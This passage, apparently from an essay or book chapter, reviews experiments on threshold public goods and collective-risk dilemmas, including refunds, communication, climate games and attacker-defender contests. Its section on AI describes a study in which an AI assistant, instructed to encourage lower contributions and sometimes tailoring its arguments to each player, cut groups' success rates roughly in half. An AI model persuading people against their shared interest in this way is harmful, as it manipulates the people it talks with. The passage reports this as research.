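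An uncertain threshold does not always reduce contributions. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2011) describes theoretical work by Michael McBride, who found that a wider range of possible thresholds increases contributions if the good is valuable enough. Nobody has a reason to give more once the group has reached a known threshold, but if the threshold might be slightly higher, another contribution could still be decisive. In the example with *V*/*c* at 10,000, a defence known to need 450,000 people gets exactly that many, while one that needs somewhere between 445,001 and 455,000 can get 455,000. A little uncertainty therefore leads to some unnecessary contributions but does not endanger the group.

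An uncertain threshold also seems to be better for cooperation than none. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* cites an earlier study in which people cooperated more under an uncertain threshold than when damage was gradual and had no threshold.

### Uncertainty about the danger

People may know what a defence requires but not how bad the threat is. In Barrett's model this uncertainty makes no difference, because a country that cares about its average outcome can treat an uncertain loss as its average. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this too, by letting the loss be anything from €10 to €20 instead of fixing it at €15. With the threshold known to be 150, all ten groups reached it. When both the loss and the threshold were uncertain, groups did about as badly as when only the threshold was uncertain.

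Barrett's result does not fully carry over to lethal threats. If people doubt that a failed defence would kill everyone, they again have some reason to fear wasting their payment. This doubt matters little if the threshold is known. Someone whose payment is certain to be decisive should pay $1,000 even if the threat has only a one in 10,000 chance of killing her. But in the example with 100,000 possible thresholds, nobody should pay if the chance of surviving a failure is more than about 9%. The students could not show this effect because they kept their unspent money whether or not their group failed.

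The timing of the danger may also be uncertain. Abou Chakra, Bumann and colleagues (2018), in *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change*, simulated pairs of players who could contribute over several rounds. When the loss could come only in the last round, and the risk fell sharply at a threshold, players did best by waiting. When it could come in a random round, or in every round, early contributions did better, because a late contribution cannot recover what a player has already lost. Not knowing the date could thus discourage the kind of waiting that Hilbe and colleagues found in their simulations.

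### Paying to find out

Studying the threat could prevent the harm that uncertainty about the threshold causes. If everyone knew the threshold, they could agree on exactly the right number of contributors and all survive. But Sally has little reason to pay for the study herself. With 410,000 others contributing, knowing the threshold would be worth only about $100 to her if she alone knew it, because it would almost never change whether she lived.

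*The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) models this choice in groups of eight that may need anywhere from zero to eight contributors. Contributing costs a tenth of a player's money, which is not refunded if the group fails. If all nine numbers are equally likely, a contribution has a one in nine chance of being decisive, whatever the others do. Contributing therefore pays only if a failed group has more than a 90% chance of losing everything.

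Players in the model can also pay to learn the threshold before they decide. Fernández Domingos and colleagues prove that this information is never worth more to a player than the cost of contributing, since a player without it can always contribute just in case. In their simulations, where successful strategies spread by imitation, groups succeeded more often at almost every level of risk if the information cost a tenth as much as a contribution. If it cost as much as a contribution, the option to buy it made groups less successful.

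The simulated buyers followed a fixed rule based on whether the threshold was high or low. They would have earned more by ignoring what they had learned, even if the information had been free, but the group benefited because buyers who saw the same threshold acted together.

Sharing the information helped groups succeed at lower risk, but it also created a second free-rider problem. One buyer can inform a whole group, so each player would prefer someone else to pay, as in the volunteer's dilemma. When players passed the information along a network, fewer of them bought it, and false reports that no contributions were needed then spread further. Success recovered after the researchers removed the sources of these reports, but people who believed such a report about a lethal threat would have no chance to recover.

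Learning how great the danger is can reduce cooperation. In *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2026), groups of six need three contributors, and the chance that a failed group loses everything varies from game to game. Some players pay to learn this chance and contribute only if it is above a level they will tolerate. When these players tolerated little risk and the information was cheap, cooperation was higher than in a population without them. When they tolerated a risk of 60% or more, cooperation was lower, because the risk they learned of was usually within their limit and so they kept their money.

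Evidence from people is more encouraging. In an experiment reported in *You Know, So I Know!* (Stangenberg and Xu, 2025), the option to buy information about an uncertain threshold raised the rate at which players provided a public good by 12 percentage points. Letting players see whether their partner had bought the information added another 11 points, mainly in pairs where both had bought it. A player who sees her partner buy information still doesn't know what he will do, but she has some reason to think he is taking the threshold seriously.

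## Trust in other people's contributions

Trusting a partner here means believing that he will contribute, and seeing him buy information is one reason to believe this. More trust does not always give Sally more reason to pay, because trust affects both the chance that enough others will pay without her and the chance that her payment is decisive.

In her group of 101, for example, she had reason to pay for an ordinary good only if she thought each of the others was between about 32% and 68% likely to pay. If everyone is certain to die when the defence fails, only the lower limit disappears. So a selfish person who can't enjoy the money before she dies may still withhold it because she trusts that enough others will pay, but not because she doubts that they will.

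Psychologists have usually treated trust purely as an aid to cooperation. In *Social Dilemmas*, Dawes (1980) concluded that people cooperate if they understand the problem and have some reason to believe that others will cooperate too. One of his examples is a battle. Each soldier is better off taking no chances whatever his comrades do, but if nobody takes any, they are routed and slaughtered. Trusting his comrades therefore gives a purely selfish soldier no reason to fight, but trust matters a great deal to the many people who are willing to do their part if they won't be doing it alone.

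People who expect others to give more tend to give more themselves. Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues, in *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game* (2001), list many experiments with this result, but they note that the cause could run the other way, since generous people may assume that others are like them. There is less evidence that people calculate whether contributing would benefit them. Rapoport (1985), in *Provision of Public Goods and the MCS Experimental Paradigm*, worked out when a person should contribute under three assumptions about her expectations. Rapoport and Eshed-Levy later asked players for their beliefs and tested whether they contributed more often when those beliefs implied they had more to gain. They found only weak support for this, according to Cartwright and Stepanova (2017), in *Efficiency in a forced contribution threshold public good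 game*.

### Separating fear from greed

Dawes and colleagues (1986) tried removing fear and greed one at a time. Each member of a group of seven had $5 and made a single choice to contribute all of it or none. If enough people contributed, everyone received $10, including those who had kept their $5. Some groups needed three contributors and others needed five.

Under the standard rules, a contributor ended up with $10 if the group succeeded and nothing if it failed, while someone who withheld ended up with $15 or $5. The money-back guarantee removed the fear of a wasted payment. The "fair share" rule removed greed as a reason to withhold, because everybody finished with $10 if the group succeeded.

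| Rule | Reasons left to withhold | Contributed when three were needed | Contributed when five were needed | Chance that a group needing five succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Fear and greed | 51% | 64% | 51% |
| Money-back guarantee | Greed | 61% | 65% | 53% |
| Fair share | Fear | 86% | 93% | 99% |

The last column shows how often a group would succeed if its members contributed independently at the observed rate. Across three replications, the guarantee was no more successful than the standard game, while the fair-share rule increased contributions significantly. Players' stated expectations of each other partly supported the idea that a guarantee undermines itself, though Dawes and colleagues thought differences in motivation mattered too.

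Certain death gives people the same incentives as a guarantee, so this result suggests that the threat of death might not make them contribute more either. But the stakes in the experiment were low, since the good was worth only twice the contribution. If each player thinks the other six will contribute independently and with equal probability, her own contribution has at most a 33% chance of being decisive. Without a guarantee, a selfish player would need at least a 50% chance to make contributing worthwhile. On these assumptions, no selfish player should have contributed under the standard rules, yet more than half of the players did.

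With the guarantee, one equilibrium has everyone contributing with the same probability, about 34% when the group needs three contributors and 66% when it needs five. In groups needing five, 65% of people contributed, close to the rate expected if everyone were selfish. The guarantee probably added so little because many people were already contributing for reasons other than money.

With higher stakes, the same equilibrium gives far fewer failures. If seven people would all die unless at least five contributed, and each valued survival at 10,000 times the contribution, each would contribute with a probability of 99.7%, and the group would fail about once in 1.6 million times. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how often such a group would die. It is better evidence that people are still tempted to leave contributing to others when they no longer fear that their own contribution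 will be wasted.

Dawes and colleagues concluded that greed was the main cause of failure. Cartwright and Stepanova report that Rapoport and Eshed-Levy challenged this by showing that fear could cause failure too, although the groups they studied also did best when the rules enforced contributions. When Cartwright and Stepanova varied the number of players and the value of the good, they found that enforced contributions do not guarantee success.

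Fear that too few others will volunteer explains why. In one of their examples, five players have 6 units each, three must volunteer for the group to succeed, and the good is worth 13 to each player. A selfish player should volunteer only if she thinks each of the others is at least 43% likely to. If everyone expects less than that, nobody volunteers and the good is not provided. Certain death if the group failed would remove this fear, and the fair-share rule removes greed, so a selfish person facing both would have no reason to withhold, whatever she believed about the others.

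### When refunds helped

Later experiments were more favourable to guarantees. Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker found that refunds significantly increased contributions. Cadsby and Maynes (1999) found the same in *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions*. They gave each member of a ten-person group 10 tokens per round and usually let them contribute any amount. Most groups played 25 rounds. The table shows how often groups with and without a guarantee reached the threshold when the possible rewards were the same.

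| Tokens needed, out of 100 | Rounds that succeeded without a guarantee | Rounds that succeeded with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 36% | 41% |
| 50 | 14% | 38% |
| 75 | 8% | 24% |

A guarantee helped most when the threshold was high, which makes sense because a higher threshold requires people to put more money at risk. Without a guarantee, one group that needed 75 tokens gave an average of 76 in rounds 6 to 10 but less than 4 in the last five rounds. With a guarantee, none of the four groups that needed 75 tokens ever averaged less than 65 over five rounds.

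However, many of these groups narrowly missed the target. One averaged 73.8 tokens over the last five rounds and failed in all five. When contributors get their money back, nobody has much reason to stop giving, but each still has a reason to give slightly less and hope someone else will make up the difference. These players lost one round's reward when they fell short, but a group facing a lethal threat would not get another round.

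Repetition probably explains part of the disagreement with Dawes and colleagues. Their players decided only once, while players in the later experiment could give up after seeing their group fail. But repetition can't explain all of it, because in the first five rounds groups that needed 75 tokens already gave about 69 on average with a guarantee and about 51 without one. Players in the later experiment could also contribute just part of their money, which may have made them respond differently.

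If the later results apply to lethal threats, the certainty of death if the defence fails should encourage contributions most when the defence demands a lot from each person or when an appeal has started badly. People who see the appeal failing would have no selfish reason to stop contributing, unless they had another use for the money in the time left.

The form of the refund also seems to matter. Jacobson and Spraggon's *No Refund, No Problem* (2025) found that optional refunds did relatively poorly when people decided afterwards whether to take them. When a refund was possible, people who were more tolerant of risk reduced their contributions relative to more cautious people. This would make sense if risk-tolerant people had little fear of losing their contributions to begin with, so that a refund did little to reassure them. Certain death if the defence fails is closer to an automatic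 refund than to an optional one, since nobody has to decide whether to ask for the money back.

### Conditional cooperation and resentment

In repeated public goods games, people usually start by giving moderate amounts and then give less and less. One explanation is that many are conditional cooperators. Kurzban and colleagues argue that these people dislike being "free ridden", which means giving noticeably more than the rest of the group. People who find that they gave more than average cut back in the next round, but those who gave less don't increase their giving to compensate. The average therefore falls, which gives others a reason to cut back too.

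Urs Fischbacher and Simon Gächter (2010) asked people how much they would give for each amount that others might give, and then had them play repeatedly. They attributed the decline in contributions to people who only partly match what others give. Giving can decline this way even if nobody free-rides completely. If everyone gives 90% of what the others gave in the previous round, contributions fall by more than half within seven rounds.

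*The possibility of co-operation*, a review chapter from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, describes a study in which Bromley and Chapagain asked 140 heads of household in a Nepalese village about contributing to shared village assets. A clear majority said they would not free-ride even if they thought others would, and only about a third treated other people's likely behaviour as decisive. These answers concern intentions, not actual payments. Bromley and Chapagain also suspected that the villagers felt safe saying this because they already had a good idea of what their neighbours would do.

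Resentment of free riders differs from the fear of wasting a payment. Sally wastes her payment if the defence fails, but she has most reason to resent free riders if it succeeds and they live at her expense. If a failed defence means certain death, she no longer has reason to fear wasting her payment, though she may still resent the free riders.

Only strong resentment should make someone risk her life, though. If Sally thinks each of the other 100 people is 50% likely to pay, she should withhold only if being exploited would feel as bad as losing about $1.5 million. If she thinks each is 70% likely to pay, she already has a selfish reason to keep her money, and resentment strengthens it.

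Even mild resentment can make a group less safe. Suppose everyone in the group feels as bad about paying while others free-ride as they would about losing another $1,000. Since they can feel this only if they survive, it has the same effect as raising the contribution from $1,000 to $2,000. In the equilibrium where everyone behaves alike, the chance that they all die rises from about one in 8,700 to about one in 4,100.

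Conditional cooperation can make such a group safer when its members expect most others to contribute, but it could lead to everyone's death when they expect few to. If Sally expects 70 of the others to contribute, a selfish person in her place would keep the money, but a conditional cooperator would pay and add to the margin of safety. If she expects only 30 to contribute, a selfish person with no other use for the money should pay in case it helps, but a conditional cooperator may give up.

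People might stop withholding contributions to avoid being exploited if they understood that withholding could kill them. The experiments on declining contributions can't show whether they would, because players kept whatever they withheld, so refusing to be exploited cost them little and often earned them money.

### Talking before deciding

If people may give up because they distrust each other, it helps to give them good reasons for trust. Simply letting them talk has a large effect. FAO describes a 1977 experiment by Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee, in which people played a prisoner's dilemma once and in secret. The share who refused to cooperate depended on what they could discuss beforehand:

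| What players could discuss | Share who did not cooperate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% |
| Only unrelated subjects | 65% |
| The game, but not their own choices | 26% |
| Anything, including promises | 16% |

Nobody could enforce these promises or find out who had broken them, so a selfish player should have ignored them. Players evidently cared about them anyway, and some warned that if you let the others down you would have to "live with it the rest of your life". In later experiments, promises were associated with more cooperation only when every member of the group made one. Getting a promise from everyone may be possible in a group of seven but almost certainly not in a group of millions.

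Promises should be easier to trust when people know the threshold, because someone whose payment decides whether the group reaches it has a selfish reason to keep her word. Nearly all of Barrett and Dannenberg's students kept their word when they knew the threshold.

In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, Wang, Jusup and colleagues (2020) tested a much more limited form of communication on 351 students in Kunming, China. Each student had 40 units and could invest zero, two or four in each of ten rounds. A group reached its target if its members averaged two units each per round. If it missed the target, everyone in the group had a 50% chance of losing whatever they had left.

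Between rounds, students in about half of the groups answered up to five yes-or-no questions, such as whether they expected to reach the target, whether they were satisfied with the group's performance and whether they wanted the group to invest more. They then saw the majority's answers. In groups of three, the success rate rose from just over 50% without these questions to over 90% with them. It rose from over 30% to over 60% in groups of seven, and from about 10% to about 20% in groups of 11. Two replications, one in northern China and one with volunteers from 33 countries, gave similar results.

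The result for the largest groups is weak evidence by itself, because there were only eight such groups in each condition and a rise from 10% to 20% amounts to about one more success. But the overall effect is impressive because success did not raise players' expected earnings. In a group that shared the cost equally and reached the target, each player kept 20 units. In a group that invested nothing, each player had an even chance of keeping 40, which also averages 20. If failure had meant losing everything for certain, players would have had much more to gain from success, and communication might have helped more.

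The questions did not win over the free riders, who invested only 0.77 units per round on average. Wang and colleagues found that communication worked by keeping other people from giving up. Groups that failed without communication usually fell further and further behind, while those that failed with it partly caught up and typically ended just short of the target. They conclude that climate negotiators may achieve more by building on existing goodwill than by trying to persuade sceptics. That advice suits only a defence that can succeed without the sceptics.

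### Payments that others can see

Watching other people pay gives better evidence than hearing them promise to. Schelling's suggestion of paying in small instalments relies on this, and Kurzban and colleagues tested it with groups of five. In each of ten rounds, players had 90 seconds to move up to 50 tokens into a group account while watching what the others had contributed. Each token in the account earned every member a third of a token, so a selfish player should have given nothing.

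When players could take tokens back before the 90 seconds ended, contributions fell from round to round. Some players left large sums in the account until the last few seconds and then withdrew them. When players could only add tokens, contributions stayed relatively stable. Seeing someone contribute is therefore a good reason to trust them only if they can't take the contribution back.

In a second experiment, players saw only the lowest contribution in the group, or only the highest. Contributions rose over time only when players saw the lowest and could not take tokens back. Three of the five groups in this condition eventually gave a lot, because players kept their contributions about one token above the lowest, which raised the lowest step by step. In the other two groups, contributions fell below 10%. Kurzban and colleagues suggest that one player who refuses to give anything can cause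 this, since the others see only a zero that never changes.

If a defence against a lethal threat needs contributions from only some of the group, one person who keeps contributing nothing should matter less. Showing people the total and the amount still needed would then be more useful than showing them the lowest contribution. But as the total approaches the amount required, more people may decide to leave the rest to others.

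### Naming the people who must pay

A group can avoid this difficulty by deciding exactly who has to contribute. In *The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems*, van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes (1983) offered small groups a good that required a certain number of fixed contributions. Groups whose members could talk named exactly as many contributors as they needed. These groups always provided the good, at close to the lowest possible cost.

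Naming people works so well because it lets Sally trust the others without making her own payment unnecessary. Suppose her group of 101 names her and 50 others. She thinks each of those 50 is 99% likely to pay, and each of the 50 unnamed people is only 1% likely to. On average she expects 50 others to pay, just as she did when she thought everyone was 50% likely to. But her chance of being decisive rises from 8% to 47%, because she has a much better idea of how many will pay. If she were certain that all 50 of the named people would pay and nobody else would, her payment would certainly decide whether she lived.

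The people chosen to contribute may resent those who are not. A lottery or a rota could make the choice seem fairer, and anyone the group picks still faces death if they don't contribute.

A greater weakness is that the defence now needs everyone on the list to pay. If each of the 51 people is 99% likely to pay, the chance that they all will is only 60%. If payments were visible, the group could notice before the deadline that someone hadn't paid and name a replacement. But if everyone knows that a replacement is available, the people on the original list have less reason to pay.

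## Experiments in which groups lose everything if they fall short

In most experiments on threshold public goods, players who withhold their money keep it even if their group fails, whereas people who died for lack of a defence would lose whatever they had withheld. The evolutionary biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) came closer to that situation in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*, using a game in which players whose group fell short risked losing everything they had not contributed.

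### The original game

Thirty groups of six people played the game, and each player started with €40. In each of ten rounds, all six simultaneously put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account, then saw what each of the others had given. They knew from the start that the group needed €120 by the end, an average of €2 per person per round.

If a group reached the target, its members kept whatever they had not contributed, and the contributions paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, there was no advertisement, and the members lost all their remaining money with a known probability. Ten groups played at each of three levels of risk. The table compares the groups' results with what each player would have kept on average if everyone had given €20 and if nobody had given anything.

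| Risk of losing everything | Average kept if everyone gives €20 | Average kept if nobody gives | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a 10% risk, it is hard to call missing the target a failure, because players who cared only about money did best by ignoring the danger. At 50%, reaching the target and giving nothing left players with the same amount on average. Players clearly stood to gain from success only at 90%, where it was worth five times as much to them on average as giving nothing, yet half of those groups still missed the target.

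### Missing by a few euros

The five groups that failed at a 90% risk collected an average of €112.80, which was €7.20 short of the target. Each member had about €21.20 left and a 90% chance of losing it, so they could expect to keep about €2.12 on average. If nobody had contributed, they would have kept an average of €4 each. Another €1.20 from each member would have secured about €20 apiece. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* describes a narrow miss as the worst possible result, since the group bears almost the whole cost of success and gets nothing for it.

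A group can get so close and still fail in at least two ways. Suppose Sally and Bob's group is €4 short with one round to go, and none of the other four players will give any more. Sally has given €20 and has €20 left. Bob has given only €8 and has €32 left. Either of them would gain by paying the €4. Sally would keep €16 instead of having a one in ten chance of keeping €20, and Bob would keep €28 instead of having a one in ten chance of keeping €32.

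But each would prefer the other to contribute, so they are in a game of chicken. They choose at the same time and have no later round to correct a mistake. If both engage in brinkmanship, each holding out in the belief that the other will give in, they fail by accident.

Sally might also refuse to pay even if she is sure that Bob won't pay. Paying would protect Bob's €32, though he has given less than half as much as she has. Refusing would cost her €14 on average and Bob almost €29. If she resents him enough to think this worthwhile, she will make the group fail on purpose.

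A total of €112.80 could arise in either case, or because players left their contributions too late. Contributing late can be advantageous, as it was in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, but when several members of a group plan to catch up at the end, the group can fall short if even one of them misjudges what the others will do.

Both problems should become less dangerous as the stakes rise. Few people would give up their lives to punish Bob, and brinkmanship should end in disaster less often. Suppose all six players have €20 left, the group needs €4, and each player can pay all of it or nothing. This is a volunteer's dilemma, and in the equilibrium where all players use the same strategy, there is about a 16% chance that nobody pays. If the payment were only a ten-thousandth of what each player stood to lose, that chance would fall to about 1 in 63,000.

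### When the loss is almost certain

In Milinski's game, players in a failed group had some chance of keeping all their remaining money. In Dannenberg and colleagues' version with a known target of €120, players in a failed group were certain to lose 90% of it. The average loss was therefore the same as in Milinski's 90% treatment, but all ten of Dannenberg's groups reached the target.

Seven of the ten groups gave exactly €120, and none gave more than €126. Contributions rose during the game, whereas in most repeated public goods games they fall. Groups that started slowly made up for it later. One would expect the opposite if people who had given their share were refusing to rescue those who had not.

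The certainty of the loss may have helped, but Dannenberg's experiment also differed in letting each player propose a total for the group to aim at, before the first round and again halfway through. The proposals were not binding. When the target was known, they averaged about €122, so players learned nothing new from them about how much the group needed, but they did learn that the others were aiming for it too. Limited messages also helped Wang and colleagues' groups, so the proposals probably explain much of the success of Dannenberg's groups.

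A larger experiment shows that groups sometimes fall short even when they know the target and stand to lose nearly everything. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2026), in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, recruited 750 British adults online rather than students in a laboratory. They played in groups of five with 40 tokens each, and again a group that fell short lost 90% of what its members had left. Players could propose a group total and pledge their own contributions.

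| Experiment | What members of a failed group lost | Share of the group's money needed | Messages between players | Groups that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milinski and colleagues | Everything, with a 90% chance | Half | None | 5 of 10 |
| Dannenberg and colleagues | 90% of what was left | Half | Proposals | 10 of 10 |
| Hurlstone and colleagues, target of 100 | 90% of what was left | Half | Proposals and pledges | 25 of 25 |
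| Hurlstone and colleagues, target of 150 | 90% of what was left | Three quarters | Proposals and pledges | 16 of 25 |

When the target was 150 tokens, about a third of the groups failed. Nearly all of the failed groups gave at least 100, so they had not given up on contributing. But their first proposals and pledges already tended to fall short of 150, although everyone knew they needed at least that much.

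The higher target requires more money, but it also makes success less valuable. A player who gives her equal share of 30 tokens keeps only 10 if the group succeeds. If it fails, she keeps one token, whereas she would have kept four by giving nothing. If the game is treated as a single choice between giving 30 tokens and giving none, she should contribute only if she thinks there is at least a one in three chance that the others will do their part. With a target of 100, where her share is 20, a one in nine chance is enough. Some fear of a wasted payment remains in these experiments, and it grows when the defence takes most of what people have.

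Hurlstone and colleagues also had some groups aim at an uncertain target of about 100 tokens, then told them halfway through that they would need about 150. Contributions jumped, but only 28% to 36% of these groups reached 150. Each player could give at most 20 more tokens in the five remaining rounds, so a group that had collected 50 by the halfway point, on schedule for a target of 100, had to give the maximum in every remaining round to reach 150.

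### Who pays when some players are richer

Everyone in these games started with the same amount, so an equal split was an obvious solution, but it is less obvious what people should do when some are richer than others. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports an experiment that compared a repeat of Milinski's game at a 90% risk with a version in which the six players were randomly assigned €20, €30, €40, €40, €50 and €60.

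The six players still had €240 between them. If each gave half, they would collect €120, with the poorest giving €10 and the richest €30. If each gave €20, the total would be the same, but the poorest would have nothing left and so would gain nothing from success. Players can share the cost very unequally and still have no reason to back out, so self-interest does not determine how much each one gives.

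The poorer players gave a larger share of what they had than the richer players did. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* likewise reports disproportionate contributions by the poor in a collective-risk game. It also found, as its title suggests, that groups would not succeed if people simply gave what they thought was fair.

One possible explanation is that players treat €2 a round as the normal contribution for everyone, though it takes the whole of a €20 endowment and only a third of a €60 one. The pattern is worrying for a shared defence because a group that relies on its poorest members will run out of money sooner than it needs to. In the game, the rich have more reason to pay because they have more to lose. Against a lethal threat, everyone would lose their lives, but the rich would find it easier to pay.

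The Max Planck Society's *A winning formula for climate change conferences?* describes a later game simulating climate negotiations, in which Milinski, Jochem Marotzke and colleagues found what Milinski called the first "positive stimulus" for cooperation in their experiments. It worked through players who stood to lose a lot and could raise the money more easily, a position the article compares to that of industrial nations.

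### Attackers and defenders

A human enemy, unlike an asteroid, might respond to how much a group spends on defending itself. Observers of real conflicts have noticed that people mobilise when their group is in danger, but *Perceived Level of Threat and Cooperation* points out that this evidence is correlational and open to other explanations. People in a threatened country may also face a draft, hear more propaganda or already be more loyal to each other. Experiments can hold these factors constant.

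De Dreu, Gross and colleagues, in *In-Group Defense, Out-Group Aggression, and Coordination Failures in Intergroup Conflict* (2016), set three attackers against three defenders. Each player received 20 experimental euros and secretly decided how much to put into their own side's fund. All the money in both funds was lost. If the attackers put in more than the defenders, the attackers took everything the defenders had left and split it equally. Otherwise, all six players kept what they had not spent. The instructions called the sides Group A and Group B and never mentioned attack or defence.

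This is one of the few experiments in which people were certain to lose everything if their defence failed. In total, 276 people took part in 46 contests. Each contest had five rounds under these rules and five more with one rule changed.

Defenders gave about 10.6 euros each on average, and attackers about 7.7. Almost all defenders gave something, while between a fifth and a third of the attackers gave nothing. The attackers won only 22.5% of the rounds. The contest destroyed almost half of the money the two sides had received.

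De Dreu and colleagues conclude that attackers gave too little, because they compare the contributions with a theoretical average of about 10 on each side. That figure seems to be a total for three players, since the probabilities they list for individual players average only about 3.4 for an attacker and 3.3 for a defender. If so, both sides gave far more than selfish players would have. *Environmental stress increases out-group aggression and intergroup conflict in humans* reports that people in a later experiment of the same kind again gave less to attack than to defence, but more to both than theory predicted. When the attackers' circumstances became unpredictable, their average contribution rose from about 7.8 to about 11, while defenders' contributions changed very little.

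Two changes to the rules help show what held the attackers back. In the first of De Dreu and colleagues' two experiments, when players could pay to punish members of their own side, the share of attackers who gave nothing fell from 23% to 13% and attackers' contributions rose, but they still won only about 24% of rounds. Defenders gave about as much as before. In the second experiment, the members of each side chose in turn, after seeing the choices made before theirs, and the attackers' success rate rose from 20% to 35%.

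So the attackers found it harder to contribute at the same time than to contribute more. An attacker who spends 15 euros in a round when the other two spend nothing usually wastes the money, but if all three spend 15, they will probably win. When they moved in turn, the second and third players could see whether the first was attacking before deciding whether to join in.

### Why defence was easier to organise

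Attackers have to choose when to attack, while defenders have to be ready all the time. In the equilibrium that De Dreu and colleagues calculated, an attacker gives nothing in more than half of rounds and occasionally gives a lot, whereas a defender gives nothing in only about 1% of rounds. Without talking, three people can follow the rule "always give something" more easily than they can pick the same round for an attack.

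Attackers also had one more reason than defenders to hold back. An attacker who contributed to a failed attack ended up poorer than one who did not, so attackers faced both greed and the fear of wasting their contribution. Defenders faced only greed, because they would lose everything if their defence failed, whether or not they had contributed. The game thus compares an ordinary threshold good with a defence against certain ruin, and people gave more reliably to the defence, as the theory predicts.

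Other differences between the two sides complicate the comparison, though. Defenders won ties, and they were protecting money they already had, which most people value more than an equal gain. De Dreu and colleagues did not vary these differences one at a time. Coordination can't fully explain the results either. Attackers won more often when they matched each other's contributions more closely, but the correlation was only 0.30.

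De Dreu and colleagues point to similar success rates outside the laboratory. By their estimates, attackers succeed in about 28% of conflicts between states and 40% of hostile takeovers, and group-hunting predators succeed in about a third of their attempts. These figures are suggestive at best, because the one for states could be from 18% to 38% depending on how one counts the unclear cases, and a wolf pack may lose a moose for reasons unrelated to free-riding.

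A defence against an enemy is also less secure than one that needs a fixed amount. Six people who need €120 can stop when they reach it, but defenders never know how much is enough, because the attackers determine the amount, and anything that helps the attackers organise raises it. When both sides could choose in turn, the defenders gave about as much as before and lost more often.

### AI players and AI persuaders

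Two studies from 2026 brought AI into the collective-risk game, one as players and the other as an adviser to the players. Huynh and colleagues had five language models play Milinski's game at 11 levels of risk, from zero to 100%, with six copies of the same model in each group. Human groups give more when the risk is higher, but four of the five models gave about 20 of their 40 units at every risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed when there was no risk.

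Most of the models could work out the better strategy when the researchers asked them separately, but they did not act on the answer. When the prompt stated that only the player's own cash mattered, GPT-5.6 Luna gave about 8 units at a 10% risk and 20 at a 90% risk, while the other models still gave similar amounts at both.

Failures by groups of Qwen3-235B players look much like the human near misses. The players typically gave 2 units each for nine rounds and then almost nothing in the tenth, finishing about 10 units short of the target of 120. But they skipped the last contribution just as often when the group didn't need it as when it did. Neither resentment nor brinkmanship would produce that pattern, so a group's total alone isn't enough to infer either motive.

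The other study, *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (Møller, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026), recruited 1,283 people to play in groups of about five. In each of five rounds, every player received 10 tokens and the group had to contribute an average of 6 per player. If it fell short, there was an 80% chance that everyone would earn nothing for that round. Some players chose an amount, chatted with an AI assistant and then made a final decision. The assistant had instructions to encourage either higher or lower contributions, and in some groups it adapted its arguments to how selfish or cooperative the player had seemed in an earlier test.

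| What players saw before the final decision | Average contribution | Successful rounds out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.30 | 3.75 |
| A fixed message encouraging contributions | 6.35 | 3.76 |
| AI encouraging higher contributions | 6.62 | 4.29 |
| The same, adapted to the player | 6.57 | 4.20 |
| AI encouraging lower contributions | 5.62 | 2.54 |
| The same, adapted to the player | 5.41 | 2.04 |

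The cooperative assistant helped mainly in the first round, while the selfish one did harm throughout the game. In the worst case, contributions fell by only 14%, but the number of successful rounds fell by almost half because most groups had been only just above the threshold.

Møller and colleagues warn that selfishness may be easier to entrench than cooperation. They may be right, but the selfish assistant also pushed harder than the cooperative one. It usually suggested giving two or three fewer tokens, while the cooperative assistant usually suggested giving one more. Players without an assistant already gave slightly more than the group needed, so the cooperative assistant had little to improve.

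### Losing money and losing one's life

Experiments like these are better at comparing conditions than at predicting how often a group would survive. Milinski's game gives reason to think that people contribute more when the danger is greater, but it does not show that half of all groups facing a 90% chance of death would fail to save themselves.

The main reason is that the players had so little to lose. In Milinski's game, a player's fair share was half of everything at stake, whereas Sally's $1,000 contribution was one ten-thousandth of what she stood to lose. Participants in Hurlstone and colleagues' experiment earned £18.73 on average, including £6 for taking part, and De Dreu's players earned less than €4 on top of their fee. With so little money at stake, a player can make a point, take a gamble or stop paying attention without losing much.

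Dannenberg and colleagues note that the prize in a collective-risk game shrinks as people pay for it. A person who has spent half her savings on a defence, however, still has her whole life to lose. In this respect, the experiments probably understate how willing people would be to keep paying under a lethal threat, especially towards the end and when the target is high.

Other features of the experiments make cooperation look easier than it would be against a real threat. The players were risking money that the researchers had just given them, which is easier to part with than savings. Contributions in Milinski's game also helped pay for a climate advertisement, so some players may have contributed to support that cause. The instructions stated the exact probability of loss, so nobody had to persuade the players that the danger existed. The news agency IPS, reporting on Milinski's results,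 concluded that people will not cooperate if others mislead them into thinking the risk is small. If a real asteroid were approaching, people would dispute the estimates of the risk, and some would refuse to believe in the asteroid at all.

The groups were also tiny. A player who can see that her group of six is €4 short knows that her next payment may well decide the outcome, while someone who is one of millions of potential donors will almost never know that. Nobody can run a collective-risk game with millions of players, but group size made a difference even in Wang and colleagues' small groups.

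The finality of death is the hardest thing to reproduce in an experiment. Players who lose everything in a game still have the rest of their money, can complain about the free riders afterwards and may do better next time. Anna Dreber, who co-wrote a commentary on Milinski's paper, told IPS that groups that had failed could learn from it if they played again. De Dreu's players all received a fresh 20 euros at the start of each round, regardless of the last result. When everyone chose at the same time, his defenders survived 77.5% of rounds. If the risk of defeat had been the same and independent in each round, and a single defeat had been fatal, 28% of the defending groups would have survived all five rounds.

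## Contracts, taxes and conscription

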